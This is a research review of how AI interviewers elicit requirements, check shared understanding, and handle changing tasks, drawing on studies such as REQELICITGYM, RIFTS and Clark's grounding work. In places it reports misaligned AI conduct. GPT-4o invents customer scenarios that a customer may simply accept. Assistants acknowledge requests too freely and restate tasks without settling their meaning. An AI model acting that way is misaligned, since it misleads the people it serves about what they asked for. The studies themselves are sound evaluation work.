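With the short instruction, which worked better here, the interviews recovered up to 60.94% of the requirements in full and another 12.76% in part, or about 74% together. Korn and colleagues give no human figure to compare this with. The task was also fairly easy, because there were only 8 requirements for the salon and 12 for the ski company, and the students had just read a role description that contained them.

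About 60% of the questions under the short instruction built on the student's answers or added a new idea, compared with 43% under the long one. New ideas can help, but they can also attribute views to the customer that the customer never expressed. When one student wasn't sure how a customer would make a booking, GPT-4o wrote out a scenario page by page. If the student simply agrees, the model's invented scenario becomes part of the requirements. GPT-4o also ended the conversation quickly when students seemed short of time, sometimes without summarizing or asking whom else to consult.

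Shen and colleagues compared single follow-up questions written by people with ones written by the same version of GPT-4o. They first took 20 questions that trained interviewers had asked in real interviews about finding an apartment, a restaurant, a hiking trail or a clinic. GPT-4o wrote its own question at each of the same points in the conversation. In a second test, GPT-4o and an analyst with three years' experience each wrote questions to avoid a named mistake, such as letting an unclear answer pass.

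| Average rating | Relevance | Clarity | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little guidance: people (out of 6) | 4.8 | 4.9 | 4.6 |
| Little guidance: GPT-4o (out of 6) | 5.0 | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| Guidance on a mistake: analyst (out of 5) | 3.5 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| Guidance on a mistake: GPT-4o (out of 5) | 4.4 | 4.5 | 4.1 |

The differences in the first test were not statistically significant, but those in the second were. Raters also thought GPT-4o's question avoided the mistake better in 87 of 128 pairs (68%). But the guidance named only one mistake at a time. When GPT-4o had to avoid all 14 mistakes on the list at once, only one question in 30 avoided them all.

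Nobody answered these questions. Instead, internet users judged whether each one would encourage an informative reply. The study is good evidence that GPT-4o could word a follow-up as well as a trained person, but it can't show whether the model would choose the right topics over a whole interview.

### Hidden requirements in a simulated interview

*REQELICITGYM* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests the choice of topics, starting from 101 descriptions of websites. Three doctoral students rewrote each description as a complete list of requirements, then wrote a short opening request that kept the main functions but left out the details. For example, a request might mention a search function without saying what people could search by. The 632 details left out of the requests are the hidden requirements, and each concerns interaction, content or visual style.

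An AI model plays the customer. It reveals a hidden requirement only when asked a relevant question, and answers any other question by saying it doesn't care. The interviewer asks one question at a time, for up to 20 turns, and another model counts the requirements revealed.

| Model | All hidden requirements | Interaction | Content | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32% | 48% | 46% | 1% |
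| Kimi K2.5 | 19% | 31% | 23% | under 1% |
| GLM-4.7 | 15% | 21% | 20% | 1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13% | 19% | 13% | under 1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 13% | 20% | 19% | under 1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 12% | 16% | under 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8% | 8% | 12% | under 1% |

These models are now about a year old, and even the best of them missed two thirds of the hidden requirements. Taking more turns did not help by itself: GPT-5.2 nearly always used all 20 and found 13% of the requirements, while DeepSeek found 32% in about 11. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped after about six. When the models reasoned step by step before each question, they asked the productive questions earlier, but only three of the seven found more requirements in total, and DeepSeek found fewer, at 19%.

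The models mostly opened new topics and seldom asked the customer to clarify something already said. Their clarifying questions were also less likely to reveal a hidden requirement. This part of the analysis is only a rough guide because it classifies just 437 of GPT-5.2's turns, whereas 101 interviews of 20 turns each would contain about 2,000.

The systems almost never asked about style. Jin and colleagues describe this as a structural weakness in uncovering subjective preferences, but they did not test what causes it. One likely reason is that a request for a search function suggests questions about searching but not about colors or layout. Another is that the site will work in any color, so a system can build it without asking. The agents in *AM-Bench* similarly asked least about missing information that did not stop them from working.

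### Working from a checklist

Models can ask about style if something reminds them to. *From Chat to Interview* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduces OntoAgent, an interviewer that works through a checklist of topics.

The checklist has three levels. Experts supply the headings at the top level, which for websites are interaction, content and style. A language model then reads descriptions of other websites, adds topics such as login or search under each heading, and merges any that overlap. Under each topic, it lists details to settle, such as filters or sorting rules, and drafts a question for each.

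In the interview, OntoAgent does the following:

1. It ranks the checklist by relevance to the opening request.
2. After each answer, it ranks the remaining details again, picks one and words a question to fit the conversation.
3. If the customer rejects a topic, such as login, it drops every detail under that topic.
4. If several questions in a row under one heading lead nowhere, it asks whether anything else there matters, and drops the heading if the customer says no.

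The researchers ran OntoAgent on GPT-5.1 and compared it in the same simulated interviews with the instructions from the earlier studies.

| Interviewer | All hidden requirements | Interaction | Content | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction to interview | 13% | 19% | 13% | under 1% |
| Korn and colleagues' long instruction | 38% | 56% | 50% | 5% |
| Korn and colleagues' short instruction | 39% | 59% | 51% | 9% |
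| Shen and colleagues' guidance on mistakes | 52% | 70% | 65% | 17% |
| OntoAgent | 69% | 74% | 64% | 55% |

Better instructions alone tripled or quadrupled the share of hidden requirements found, so the low scores in the first set of interviews reflect the bare instruction the models were given as well as their abilities. OntoAgent's advantage over the best instruction came almost entirely from style, and it did no better on content.

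The order of the questions also mattered. Adding the checklist alone raised the share the plain model found from 13% to 41%, a smaller gain than the guidance on mistakes produced without a checklist. Ranking the topics at the start raised it to 58%, ranking them again after each answer raised it to 64%, and dropping dead ends raised it to 69%. With six other models in place of GPT-5.1, OntoAgent found between 55% and 68%.

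The test suited OntoAgent unusually well. The three headings on OntoAgent's checklist match the test's three categories of hidden requirements, and OntoAgent learned its topics from other websites in the same collection. In a small trial, six students playing the salon and ski customers rated OntoAgent's effectiveness at 5.87 out of 7, against 5.11 for the best alternative.

A checklist drawn from other clinics' booking systems would probably include "How do patients cancel?" but not a question about a paper list that one receptionist keeps. A good question about cancelling might uncover the list.

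### Needs inferred from a transcript

An AI system can also look for unstated needs after an interview. *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations* (Sivakumar, Lochner and colleagues, 2026) describes LENS, a system that reads the transcript together with a description of the organization's software. It lists what people asked for and then infers what else might help them, but it doesn't ask questions itself.

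The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to run LENS on 12 interviews, each about an hour long, at the cybersecurity company eSentire. In one interview, staff described how they assess analysts' performance, which includes spending two hours a month per analyst listening to recorded calls. LENS suggested software that would transcribe the calls and check their quality.

Two experts at the company separately judged 104 suggestions of this kind. One thought 73% would save time and the other 77%. They agreed only moderately on which ones, with a kappa of 0.54, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In about half of their comments, they complained that a suggestion lacked technical detail. In others, they pointed out that a suggestion needed data the system might not be able to reach, or a function the company's software did not have.

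A suggestion can save time without being something the interviewee needs, and nobody reported checking these suggestions with the interviewees. When LENS listed explicit requests, two thirds of its false positives came from treating a mention of manual work as a request to automate it. A similar system might read about the receptionist's paper list and propose an app to replace it, when the receptionist likes the paper and only needs to hear the voicemails sooner. An analyst could safely turn such a suggestion into the next question, "Would it help if the list were on the screen?"

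### Questions that people can answer

In software tasks, researchers can check whether the answer to a question improved the work. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig removed different kinds of information from reports of software problems. Without that information, a coding agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%.

Information about the error, such as the error message, had the strongest link with success. Details of how to make the fix came next, and a description of the expected behavior had a weaker link. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this order is tentative. Still, only 10% of GPT-5's questions were about the error, while 30% were about the steps to reproduce the problem.

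The researchers then checked which questions a user could answer. They counted a question as answerable if the full report contained the answer and the shortened one did not. By this measure, only about 37% of GPT-5's questions were answerable. These examples show how answerable questions tended to differ from unanswerable ones.

| What helps | Answerable | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for evidence the person can share | "Share the stack trace" (the record of where the program failed) | "What is the middleware execution order?" |
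| Ask for a specific fact | "Which Python version?" | "What is the optimal version?" |
| Ask for the smallest useful piece | A 10-line script that shows the problem | "Describe your entire architecture" |
| Ask about something the person can do or see | Run a test and share the output | "What would happen if you refactored?" |

The measure is imperfect because a real user may know things that aren't in the report. But the same advice works at the clinic, where "Can you show me last week's booking screen?" is easier to answer than "What drives your attendance rate?"

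Asking more questions did not reliably help. As the number rose, success leveled off and a smaller share of the questions were answerable. In a test on 250 shortened reports, the agent solved 22.4% without questions, 35.6% after GPT-5 asked roughly five questions, and 41.6% with the full report. GPT-5's questions recovered roughly two thirds of the success lost by shortening the reports, although most of them had no answer in the report. CLARITI, a small model that Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained to ask relevant and answerable questions, did about as well with three questions.

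Whether a question helps also depends on who answers it. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Just Ask*, gave six models short requests for games, apps and websites, and let them question a simulated user before writing a full list of requirements. Depending on the model, 20% to 33% of the questions clarified at least one real requirement. On average, the share was 45% when the user gave precise answers, 21% when the user kept changing their mind, and 18% when the user was vague.

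GPT-5.6 Sol asked the least productive questions but wrote the best documents. Chen and colleagues scored each document by adding a point for every requirement it covered, subtracting one for every requirement it contradicted, and dividing by the total number of requirements. With the precise user, both GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro usually stopped after two or three rounds. GPT-5.6 Sol's questions clarified only 1.4 requirements each, compared with 3.5 for Gemini's, but its documents scored 0.84, compared with 0.44 for Gemini's.

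The researchers conclude that a model must also understand and combine the answers it receives. Good guessing probably matters even more. An average task has 193 requirements, and three questions at GPT-5.6 Sol's rate would settle about four of them. Even ten questions in each round would settle only about 42. GPT-5.6 Sol must have inferred most of what it got right from the opening request and its knowledge of similar software. It also played the simulated user, which may have helped it. Interviews improved the documents overall, but a high score partly reflects knowing what users usually want, which helps least with the things that make one clinic different from another.

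### What models probe and what they miss

Models do best when a need follows from something the person has mentioned, such as what a search should cover or which staff should have access to a booking system. In the salon and ski interviews, the requirements that GPT-4o recovered most often were all about functions. Models do worse on subjects that the person's request doesn't suggest, and a checklist can add only the subjects somebody thought to include.

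AI systems also learn too little from people's reactions. *τ-Rec-Books* (Narasimhan and Narasimhan, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, on requests for a book from a simulated user. When a suitable book existed, the models' average success rate was 97.5% if the user stated every requirement at the start, 75.6% if the user gave most of them only when asked, and 28.3% if the user never stated some of them but accepted or rejected each book the model proposed.

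In the middle condition, one broad question was enough to learn all the unstated requirements, but GPT-6.1 Sol learned nothing from the user in 40% to 49% of its attempts. When it learned all of them, it always succeeded. This was easy to fix with an instruction to ask about unstated requirements, which led all four models to succeed at least 93.1% of the time.

The last condition is harder. In 78% of the failures, the model recommended a book without first proposing it to the user. A script that proposed popular books until the user accepted one succeeded 62% of the time, and a script that used each rejection to rule out possible requirements succeeded 96% of the time. On a smaller set of tasks, explaining to the models what a rejection meant raised their success rate to between 71% and 83%, while the second script solved every task.

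Real people do reveal some needs only when they react to a suggestion. Narasimhan and Narasimhan looked at 11,348 conversations in which people recommended movies to each other. Of the first preferences people expressed for a genre, period or country, 36% came up unprompted, 52% in answer to a question and 12% only after a suggestion. However, most people can eventually explain why they rejected something, unlike the simulated book reader, which never gives a reason.

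Simulated interviewees can make AI interviewers look better or worse than they are. They make the job too easy because they have every answer ready in words, whereas a real person may have a skill they can't describe or a reason to hide a problem, such as doctors running late. They can also make interviewers look worse, because questions are scored against an answer key. An interviewer gets no credit for a sensible question that the key doesn't cover, such as whether a website should work for blind users.

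Changing the simulated user can also change the score. DeepSeek's success rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points when AI models, instead of fixed rules, answered for the book reader, mostly because DeepSeek learned fewer of the requirements.

Checks against real people are limited. Jin and colleagues report that their simulated customer agreed well with "real users" about when to reveal a requirement, with a kappa of 0.73 over 33 interviews. But those interviews, 15 about a salon and 18 about ski resorts, match the ones in which students played the customer for Korn and colleagues. If they are the same interviews, the simulated customer was compared with students playing a role rather than with real customers.

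The receptionist's "That one was fine" would be hard to reproduce in any of these tests. A simulated user who knows only a list of requirements wouldn't make a puzzling remark like that, so the tests can't show whether a model would notice one.

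## Checking that both sides mean the same thing

Suppose the analyst asks which appointments count as missed, and the manager answers, "The ones where the patient doesn't turn up." The analyst says "got it" and starts counting. The analyst will include a patient who cancelled ten minutes beforehand, but the manager would not, and neither realizes that their definitions differ.

Common ground is what the parties to a conversation share, when each knows it is shared and assumes the others know this too. In grounding, they exchange evidence to establish that they have understood each other well enough for their purpose. The analyst's "Got it" was too weak as evidence for this purpose.

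### Presenting and accepting

Clark and Schaefer (1989), in *Contributing to Discourse*, argued that it takes two people to add to the common ground. Many theories of conversation assumed that a speaker does this simply by saying the right sentence. In their model, the speaker presents something for the listener to consider, and the listener then accepts it by giving evidence of having understood. If the evidence shows a problem, they deal with it before going on.

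One example comes from a recorded British conversation. A man asks how much Norman "gets off", the listener says "pardon", and the man repeats the question. The listener then answers "oh, only Friday and Monday", which shows she or he took the question to be about days. If the answer had been "about six hundred pounds a month", the man would have known that something had gone wrong.

People stop checking when the speaker and listener both believe that the listener has understood well enough for current purposes. Clark and Schaefer call this the grounding criterion. A loose definition of a missed appointment may be enough if the manager only wants to know whether they are becoming more common, but the clinic needs a stricter one if it will judge a new system by the number.

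Clark and Schaefer rank the evidence a listener can give roughly from weakest to strongest. The examples in the table apply their ranking to a manager who says "count the missed ones".

| Kind of evidence | What the analyst might do |
|---|---|
| Continued attention | Keep looking at the manager |
| A relevant next contribution | Ask which months to cover |
| Acknowledgement | Say "uh huh" or "I see" |
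| Demonstration | Say "so, every slot where the doctor had nobody to see" |
| Display | Repeat "the missed ones" |

This order works better for a telephone number than for the word "missed". Repeating the exact words shows that the analyst heard them, but people who define "missed" differently would repeat it identically. Clark and Schaefer themselves distinguish hearing an utterance correctly from understanding what the speaker meant. A paraphrase is more useful for a word with several meanings, because it may reveal a wrong reading.

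The ranking is based more on argument and examples than on measurement. The recordings were of casual talk and contained no gestures or eye contact, so Clark and Schaefer could not study continued attention. They also held that each acceptance must itself be accepted, with weaker evidence each time. Traum, who revised their model, questions whether a reply to an earlier remark needs any acknowledgement. He also notes that people acknowledge one another much more often in some media than in others, so a missing "uh huh" means less in an email than in a meeting.

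### Repair

A repair fixes a problem with hearing or understanding. In ordinary conversation, listeners prompt a repair about once every 1.4 minutes on average, across twelve languages from eight language families. It is therefore normal for an analyst to stop the manager several times in a short meeting to clarify something.

The speaker can also discover the problem from the listener's reply. In another of Clark and Schaefer's recordings, somebody asks who "evaluates" a property and is told that the surveyor does. The questioner says no, and explains that they meant who sets the asking price. The listener had not noticed any ambiguity, so only the questioner could start this repair. The specific answer revealed the misunderstanding, which an "okay" would have hidden.

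### Why people start with a rough description

People seldom describe everything precisely at the start, even though doing so could avoid repairs. In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) explain this with the principle of least collaborative effort. They propose that speakers and listeners minimize the work they do together, from the first attempt at a description until both accept it. When a speaker lacks the time to find a perfect description, or doesn't know what the listener would understand, it can take less work overall to offer a rough one and let the listener help fix it.

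They tested the idea on eight pairs of students. A screen separated the two students in each pair, and both had the same 12 cards showing abstract figures. One student, the director, had to get the other to arrange the cards in a particular order. Each pair did this six times, with the same figures in a new order each time, and could talk as much as they liked.

Directors used an average of 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the sixth. Their turns per figure fell from 3.7 to about one. One director first described a figure as a person ice skating with two arms stuck out in front, and ended up calling it "the ice skater". Pairs placed only 2% of the figures wrongly, so they were not sacrificing accuracy for speed.

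The short names depended on earlier work. Matchers asked directors to confirm an added detail for 37% of the figures on the first round and 2% by the sixth. Sometimes the matcher's description replaced the director's. One director described a person carrying something that looked like an upside-down hat. The matcher asked whether this was "the guy that's pointing to the left again", and the director used the matcher's version on the next round.

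At the clinic, the manager and the analyst started using the word "missed" without discussing late cancellations and refilled slots. They should have had that discussion first, so that the one word could stand for everything they agreed.

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs also warn that a listener who continues the conversation may not have understood. The listener may not recognize the misunderstanding, or may be pretending to understand.

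### Why it helps to take part and to see the work

In *Speaking while monitoring addressees for understanding* (Clark and Krych, 2004), a director told a builder how to assemble ten small Lego models. In 14 pairs the director could see the builder's blocks, and in another 14 a barrier hid them. Ten more directors recorded instructions for builders who would listen later. Those builders could pause and rewind the recording but couldn't ask questions.

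| | Average time per model | Models with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Talking, blocks visible | 90 seconds | 4% |
| Talking, blocks hidden | 194 seconds | 5% |
| Recorded instructions | 245 seconds to build | 39% |

Talking made a large difference to accuracy. The builder who worked from the worst recording got all ten models wrong. Clark and Krych then gave the same recording to a second builder, who got nine wrong. The fault was probably in the instructions, which the director had recorded without a builder there to reveal what was unclear.

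Seeing the blocks mainly saved time. On the model timed in detail, pairs spent 21% of their time checking when the blocks were hidden and 5% when they were visible. Seeing each other's faces made no significant difference. Builders also used their hands to ask questions. In about 40% of a sample of their actions, builders held a block just above where it might go, so the director could approve it or change the instruction before they attached it.

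Clark and Krych cite an experiment by Schober and Clark (1989) in which people who overheard a conversation made more mistakes about it than the person addressed. Speakers adjust to the listener they are watching, and an overhearer can't prompt them to do so. A colleague who reads the transcript of the analyst's meeting may understand less than the analyst, even though both have the same words.

A director can see at a glance that a blue block is in the wrong place. A manager can't check "212 missed appointments" the same way, because a wrong total looks much like a right one. The analyst has to show the manager individual appointments, where a mistake is visible.

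### What the medium changes

The easiest way to check understanding depends on how people communicate. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, compare media by eight features. In face-to-face conversation, people share a place, see each other, hear each other, receive words as the speaker produces them, can both send signals at once, and take turns in order. Email lacks these six features but has the other two, which are that the reader can go back over a message and the writer can revise it before sending.

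These features affect eleven sources of difficulty in communicating. The speaker has to formulate and produce a message, and the listener has to receive and understand it. Both have to start the conversation, cope with delays and poor timing, change speakers, show each other things, deal with mistakes, and make repairs. Changing speakers takes almost no effort across a table, but may take a day by email. People therefore try to do more in each email and avoid relying on the other person to correct them.

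An analyst sitting with the manager can offer a rough definition and watch for a frown. Over email, the analyst would do better to send several difficult cases together, with a proposed answer to each.

How carefully people check also depends on their purpose. People who called British directory enquiries repeated the number back more than 70% of the time, because a single wrong digit would make it useless. Clark and Brennan also describe a father who keeps testing whether his five-year-old has understood an instruction after the child is satisfied. Similarly, the person who will face the consequences of a mistake, usually the manager at the clinic, may need to decide how much checking is enough.

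In a text chat, an AI system can write a page-long restatement with almost no effort, but the person still has to read it. Under the principle of least collaborative effort, the work on both sides counts, so the restatement should be short.

### Settling what "missed" means

This research suggests a procedure that the manager and the analyst could finish in a few minutes:

1. **Restate the point in different words.** The analyst says, "You want to count every slot where the doctor had nobody to see." This gives the manager something definite to reject, which "got it" did not.
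2. **Give instances, especially difficult ones.** The analyst describes a few appointments and asks which of them count. It is better if the manager answers before hearing the analyst's view, because agreeing is easy.
3. **Show partial work.** Before counting a year of appointments, the analyst counts one week and lists each appointment with the reason for including it or leaving it out.
4. **Ask for a correction.** "Which of these looks wrong to you?" invites the manager to search for a mistake. "Is that okay?" invites a yes.

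The choice of instances matters most. This table shows how three plausible definitions of "missed" would treat four appointments.

| Appointment | The patient gave no warning | The doctor's slot stayed empty | The patient went untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient gives no warning, and the slot stays empty | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| The patient cancels ten minutes before, and the slot stays empty | Doesn't count | Counts | Counts |
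| The patient gives no warning, but someone waiting at the desk takes the slot | Counts | Doesn't count | Counts |
| The clinic cancels because the doctor is ill | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Counts |

The late cancellation and the refilled slot are enough to tell the three definitions apart. If the manager counts the late cancellation but not the refilled slot, the manager cares about idle doctors. If the answers fit none of the three definitions, the manager is using a fourth. Most people would probably offer the patient who gives no warning and leaves an empty slot as their example, but it doesn't help as a check because everyone counts that patient.

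However, one successful example may not show that two people are following the same rule. Tomlin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Language Use in a Collaborative Situated Game*, recorded 18 pairs of people solving puzzles in the video game Portal 2. In one scene, two players face each other, and one tells the other to go right. They discover that they might mean different directions, so the player who has to move steps to one side and says "this way". That settles the word for a moment, but when the next instruction is to go left, the moving player overcorrects and goes to the other player's left. They need this second instruction to find out that each has switched to the other's point of view.

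After agreeing on one case, the analyst should likewise ask about a different one. If the manager says that a late cancellation counts, the analyst can ask about one where the receptionist filled the slot.

### How AI systems ground in real conversations

A 2024 study by Shaikh and others reported that language models initiate few of the grounding acts, such as asking for clarification, that people use to establish understanding. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) then examined logs of real conversations from Microsoft's Bing Chat and from WildChat, where people used OpenAI models in exchange for sharing their data. It compared these with MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations in which one person plays the assistant for another.

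A language model labelled the turns, and its labels matched human labels reasonably well on a small sample. "Overresponded" means the assistant gave more than the user had reasonably asked for.

| Share of turns | With an AI assistant | With a human assistant |
|---|---|---|
| User corrected or reworded something | about 23% | about 7% |
| User clarified | 6% | 3% |
| Assistant clarified | 2% | 2% |
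| Assistant overresponded | 45% | 5% |

Shaikh and colleagues say that language models are three times less likely to clarify than humans, but the humans in that comparison are the models' users. People who played the assistant clarified just as rarely as the models did, so we can't conclude from these logs that a person in the same job would have asked more. The human assistants may have had less need to clarify, because their users corrected them less often. The tasks also differed, which the researchers say makes direct comparison difficult.

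Users of AI systems also made about 16 times as many follow-up requests as the systems did, while users with human assistants made only 1.7 times as many as the assistants did. This difference is more striking, but one of the researchers' examples of a follow-up is a user asking for a longer story, and an assistant has less reason to make a request like that.

The overlong answers may be a substitute for asking users what they want. A system that is unsure which of three things a user means can supply all three, but the user then has to find the right one and so does much of the work of grounding.

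Early misunderstandings predict later ones. In WildChat, the chance that a user's turn dealt with a misunderstanding was 12% at the first turn, but 30% if the previous turn had also dealt with one. In Bing Chat, the figures were 8% and 32%. The first failure may not have caused the next, since a difficult request or a demanding user could lead to both, but it is still a useful warning. After one correction, an AI system would do well to restate the whole task before trying again, because fixing only the detail the user mentioned leaves a nearly one-in-three chance of another correction. Some users abandon the conversation and start over instead. Among people with several WildChat sessions, 10.7% of sessions were fresh attempts at something they had tried in the previous half hour.

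Shaikh and colleagues also built a test called RIFTS from 1,740 opening messages in WildChat. A model passes if it clarifies, follows up or simply answers, depending on what the message needs. Models from 2024 and early 2025 scored 23% on average, below the 33% expected from random choice. They answered clear requests directly 96% of the time, but clarified or followed up as needed on only 2% of the others.

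The score is harsh because another model decided what each message needed by predicting how the user would continue. Those predictions were better than chance but far from reliable. In one message labeled as needing clarification, the user asks what causes tailbone pain, and a short list of causes would be a reasonable reply. Adding an instruction to clarify or follow up, only when a second predictor indicated it was needed, raised a small Llama model's score to 54%. The researchers trained the two predictors on separate conversations to keep the test fair, but all those conversations came from WildChat, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere.

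### Whether people and AI develop a shorthand

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's pairs became faster because they built up names they both understood. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested whether the same happens when one partner is an AI model. Forty people each worked with GPT-4.1 over text chat. A helper could see a target pattern of four pieces, and a worker had to build it from 24 similar-looking ones. Half the people played the helper and half the worker. In half the pairs, the helper also received pictures of the worker's progress. After a practice puzzle, each pair solved four puzzles that used the same pieces in new arrangements.

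Pairs with a shared view solved significantly more puzzles, as we would expect from earlier studies of human pairs. But pairs did not get better with practice, whether or not they had a shared view.

The number of words is harder to interpret. With a shared view, human helpers used fewer words as the puzzles went on, much like the directors with the abstract figures. GPT-4.1 did not, and kept giving descriptions such as "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern" when "the checkerboard" would have been enough. Without a shared view, GPT-4.1's messages became shorter, but the researchers attribute this to a lack of grounding behavior, such as requests for clarification. Shorter messages are a sign of common ground only if the work stays accurate, and these pairs were already making more mistakes.

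The human partners did much of the adapting. GPT-4.1 referred to pieces by identification numbers from its own software, and some participants adopted them in instructions such as "put ID0 on 0,0". This is a kind of shared language, but a person has to remember which piece each number refers to.

Human pairs in earlier studies talked more when they could not see the work. The pairs with GPT-4.1 did not, and they clarified and repaired less than pairs with a shared view. In one exchange, a worker asked "is that right?" GPT-4.1 replied that it couldn't see the worker's progress and gave the next instruction, when it could have asked the worker to describe the board. In another, a person told it to turn a piece by 90 degrees, then had to repeat this when the same piece came up in the next puzzle. Poelitz and colleagues treat this as forgetting a repair, though the instruction did not say it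 applied to later puzzles.

The study included no human pairs, so differences in the task or the chat window might explain some of the results. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's students talked aloud and had six rounds. But their biggest improvement came between the first round and the second, so a lack of practice probably doesn't fully explain the results. GPT-4.1 is well behind current models, and Poelitz and colleagues cite two other studies from 2026 in which people and AI systems did settle on shared names for objects.

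People may make the problem worse. Poelitz and colleagues cite earlier work in which participants were less willing to repair a misunderstanding when they believed their partner was an AI.

### When a restatement counts as evidence

An AI system can easily restate a request, but it may do so without having settled on the meaning it will act on. Poelitz and colleagues point out that a model can repeat a partner's terms even when the two have no shared plan. Shaikh and colleagues found that AI assistants acknowledged users' requests too freely, while users kept correcting them.

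People can also say "I see" when they don't understand. In both cases, it matters whether the worker would have said the same thing after misunderstanding. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the manager thinks there is a 70% chance that the system will use the right definition of "missed". A system with the right definition gives an acceptable paraphrase 95% of the time, and one with the wrong definition does so 90% of the time. An acceptable paraphrase should raise the manager's confidence only to 71%. Now suppose the manager asks about the late cancellation and the refilled slot. If a system with the wrong definition would get both right only 20% of the time, two correct answers should raise the manager's confidence to 92%.

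So the objection is strong against a general restatement, such as "I'll analyze missed appointments to identify opportunities for improvement," which fits every definition of a missed appointment. It is weaker against a specific one, such as "I'll count late cancellations, but leave out any slot that another patient filled." Few definitions match that sentence, so the manager can correct it if it's wrong, even if it reveals little about how the model works. The manager still has to notice the mistake, which participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study often failed to do.

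Even when a model answers correctly about cases, its work still needs checking, because it may not act on those answers. In Su and Cardie's tests, models that recognized an ambiguous question usually answered it anyway. A system could sort the manager's cases correctly and then write a program that counts every appointment coded as non-attendance, even those where someone else took the slot.

The manager can test this without deciding whether the system understands anything. The analyst or the system runs the count for last Tuesday, when the first cancellation was one the receptionist has already explained. If the appointment that "was fine" is counted as missed, the program is using the wrong definition, even if the system described the right one well.

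## Revising the task when it changes

Suppose the manager and the analyst have agreed on what "missed" means, and the analyst brings back a list of last month's missed appointments. The manager reads it and says, "I didn't know so many were at the evening clinic. Let's look at just those." The task has changed, though nobody misunderstood it, and the analyst has to work out how much of the original task still applies.

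### Why tasks change after work begins

Again, the manager discovered a need only by seeing a result. In design, the problem and the solution often change together in this way. Some of the developers in SWE-chat who pushed back on Claude Code's work had probably changed their minds about what they wanted when they saw it.

Building also exposes choices that the description left open. Suppose the manager has asked for a text to every patient two days before an appointment. While writing the program, the analyst finds that some patients share a phone number with a parent or partner, who would then learn about the appointment. The manager now has to decide what to do about these patients, a question that hadn't come up before. Swartout and Balzer argued in 1982 that people can't finish specifying a system before they start to build it, partly because they can't foresee all such questions.

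Better questions on the first day would prevent some of these changes, but not all, so the worker also has to be good at adapting to them.

### Four kinds of change

| Kind of change | What the manager might say | What the analyst has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a detail | "Leave out patients under 16." | Apply it and keep everything else |
| Replacing a detail | "Send the text one day before, not two." | Find every place that used the old value |
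| Withdrawing a detail | "Forget what I said about under-16s." | Remove it, and undo whatever followed from it |
| Switching to another task | "Now draft a letter to the people on the list." | Work out which earlier details carry over |

An added detail may be a new decision or something the manager knew all along. The analyst does the same thing in both cases.

Switching tasks is harder than it looks because the new task usually reuses part of the old one. The letter needs the agreed definition of "missed" but not the timing of the reminders.

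People also discuss changes they never make. If the manager says, "Should we count the flu clinic? No, leave it," the task stays the same, but the conversation now contains a requirement that doesn't apply.

### When details arrive late

An earlier result covers only added details. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 complete instructions, for tasks such as writing a function or querying a database, into pieces. One instruction asks how long Jay will need to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, a simulated user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives his hourly rate, the target and the melting rate in later messages, with at most one piece in each.

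Across 15 models, scores were on average 39% lower than with the complete instruction. Models that received all the pieces as a list in one message kept about 95% of their original score, so the rewording did not cause the drop. Models also became less predictable, with the gap between a model's best and worst attempts at the same instruction more than doubling.

Laban and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to early guessing. The models filled in missing details themselves, proposed a full solution too soon, and still relied on it when the real details arrived. The scoring even favored the models. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) point out in the conference version of the paper that a model received credit for its best answer at any point in the conversation.

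The models in that study, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are now old, and late details do not always hurt newer ones. *DynaRev* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Qwen3.8-Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 on web tasks such as finding a flight. For 30 of the tasks, it compared giving every requirement at the start with adding some along the way. Adding some later improved the result in 32% of cases, worsened it in 28% and made no difference in the rest. GPT-6.1 Sol did better when details came late, and Claude Opus 5.5 did worse.

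Thirty tasks are too few to be conclusive, but they don't show a general loss anywhere near 39%. The kind of work may explain part of the difference. An agent that has already found flights can apply "nonstop only" to those results, but an answer about snowballs is wrong if it ignores the melting.

### Turning a fixed problem into a changing one

To test real changes of mind, researchers need to know the right answer after the last change. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, get one by working backwards. They start with an existing problem that has a checkable answer, and make it the user's final request. Then they invent a history that leads up to it:

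1. A language model separates the problem into a goal and its details, such as booking a table in Brooklyn for a vegan.
2. To add a detail, the simulated user holds it back until a later message.
3. To replace a detail, the user first gives a wrong value, such as New York, and later corrects it to Brooklyn.
4. To switch tasks, the user first asks for something related, such as a list of restaurants, and then moves on to the booking.

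The conversation always ends at the original problem, so the original check still works. The researchers also discard histories in which an invented detail would change the final answer.

In the main test, each conversation contained two added details, two replacements and two switches. These are the results for six of the nine models, with the score on the fixed problem first, then the score after six changes.

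| Model | Arithmetic | Database queries | Search | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 99.0% → 80.5% | 80% → 71% | 65% → 57% | 86% → 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0% → 82.0% | 75% → 72% | 51% → 40% | 86% → 84% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5% → 79.5% | 75% → 68% | 55% → 52% | 86% → 72% |
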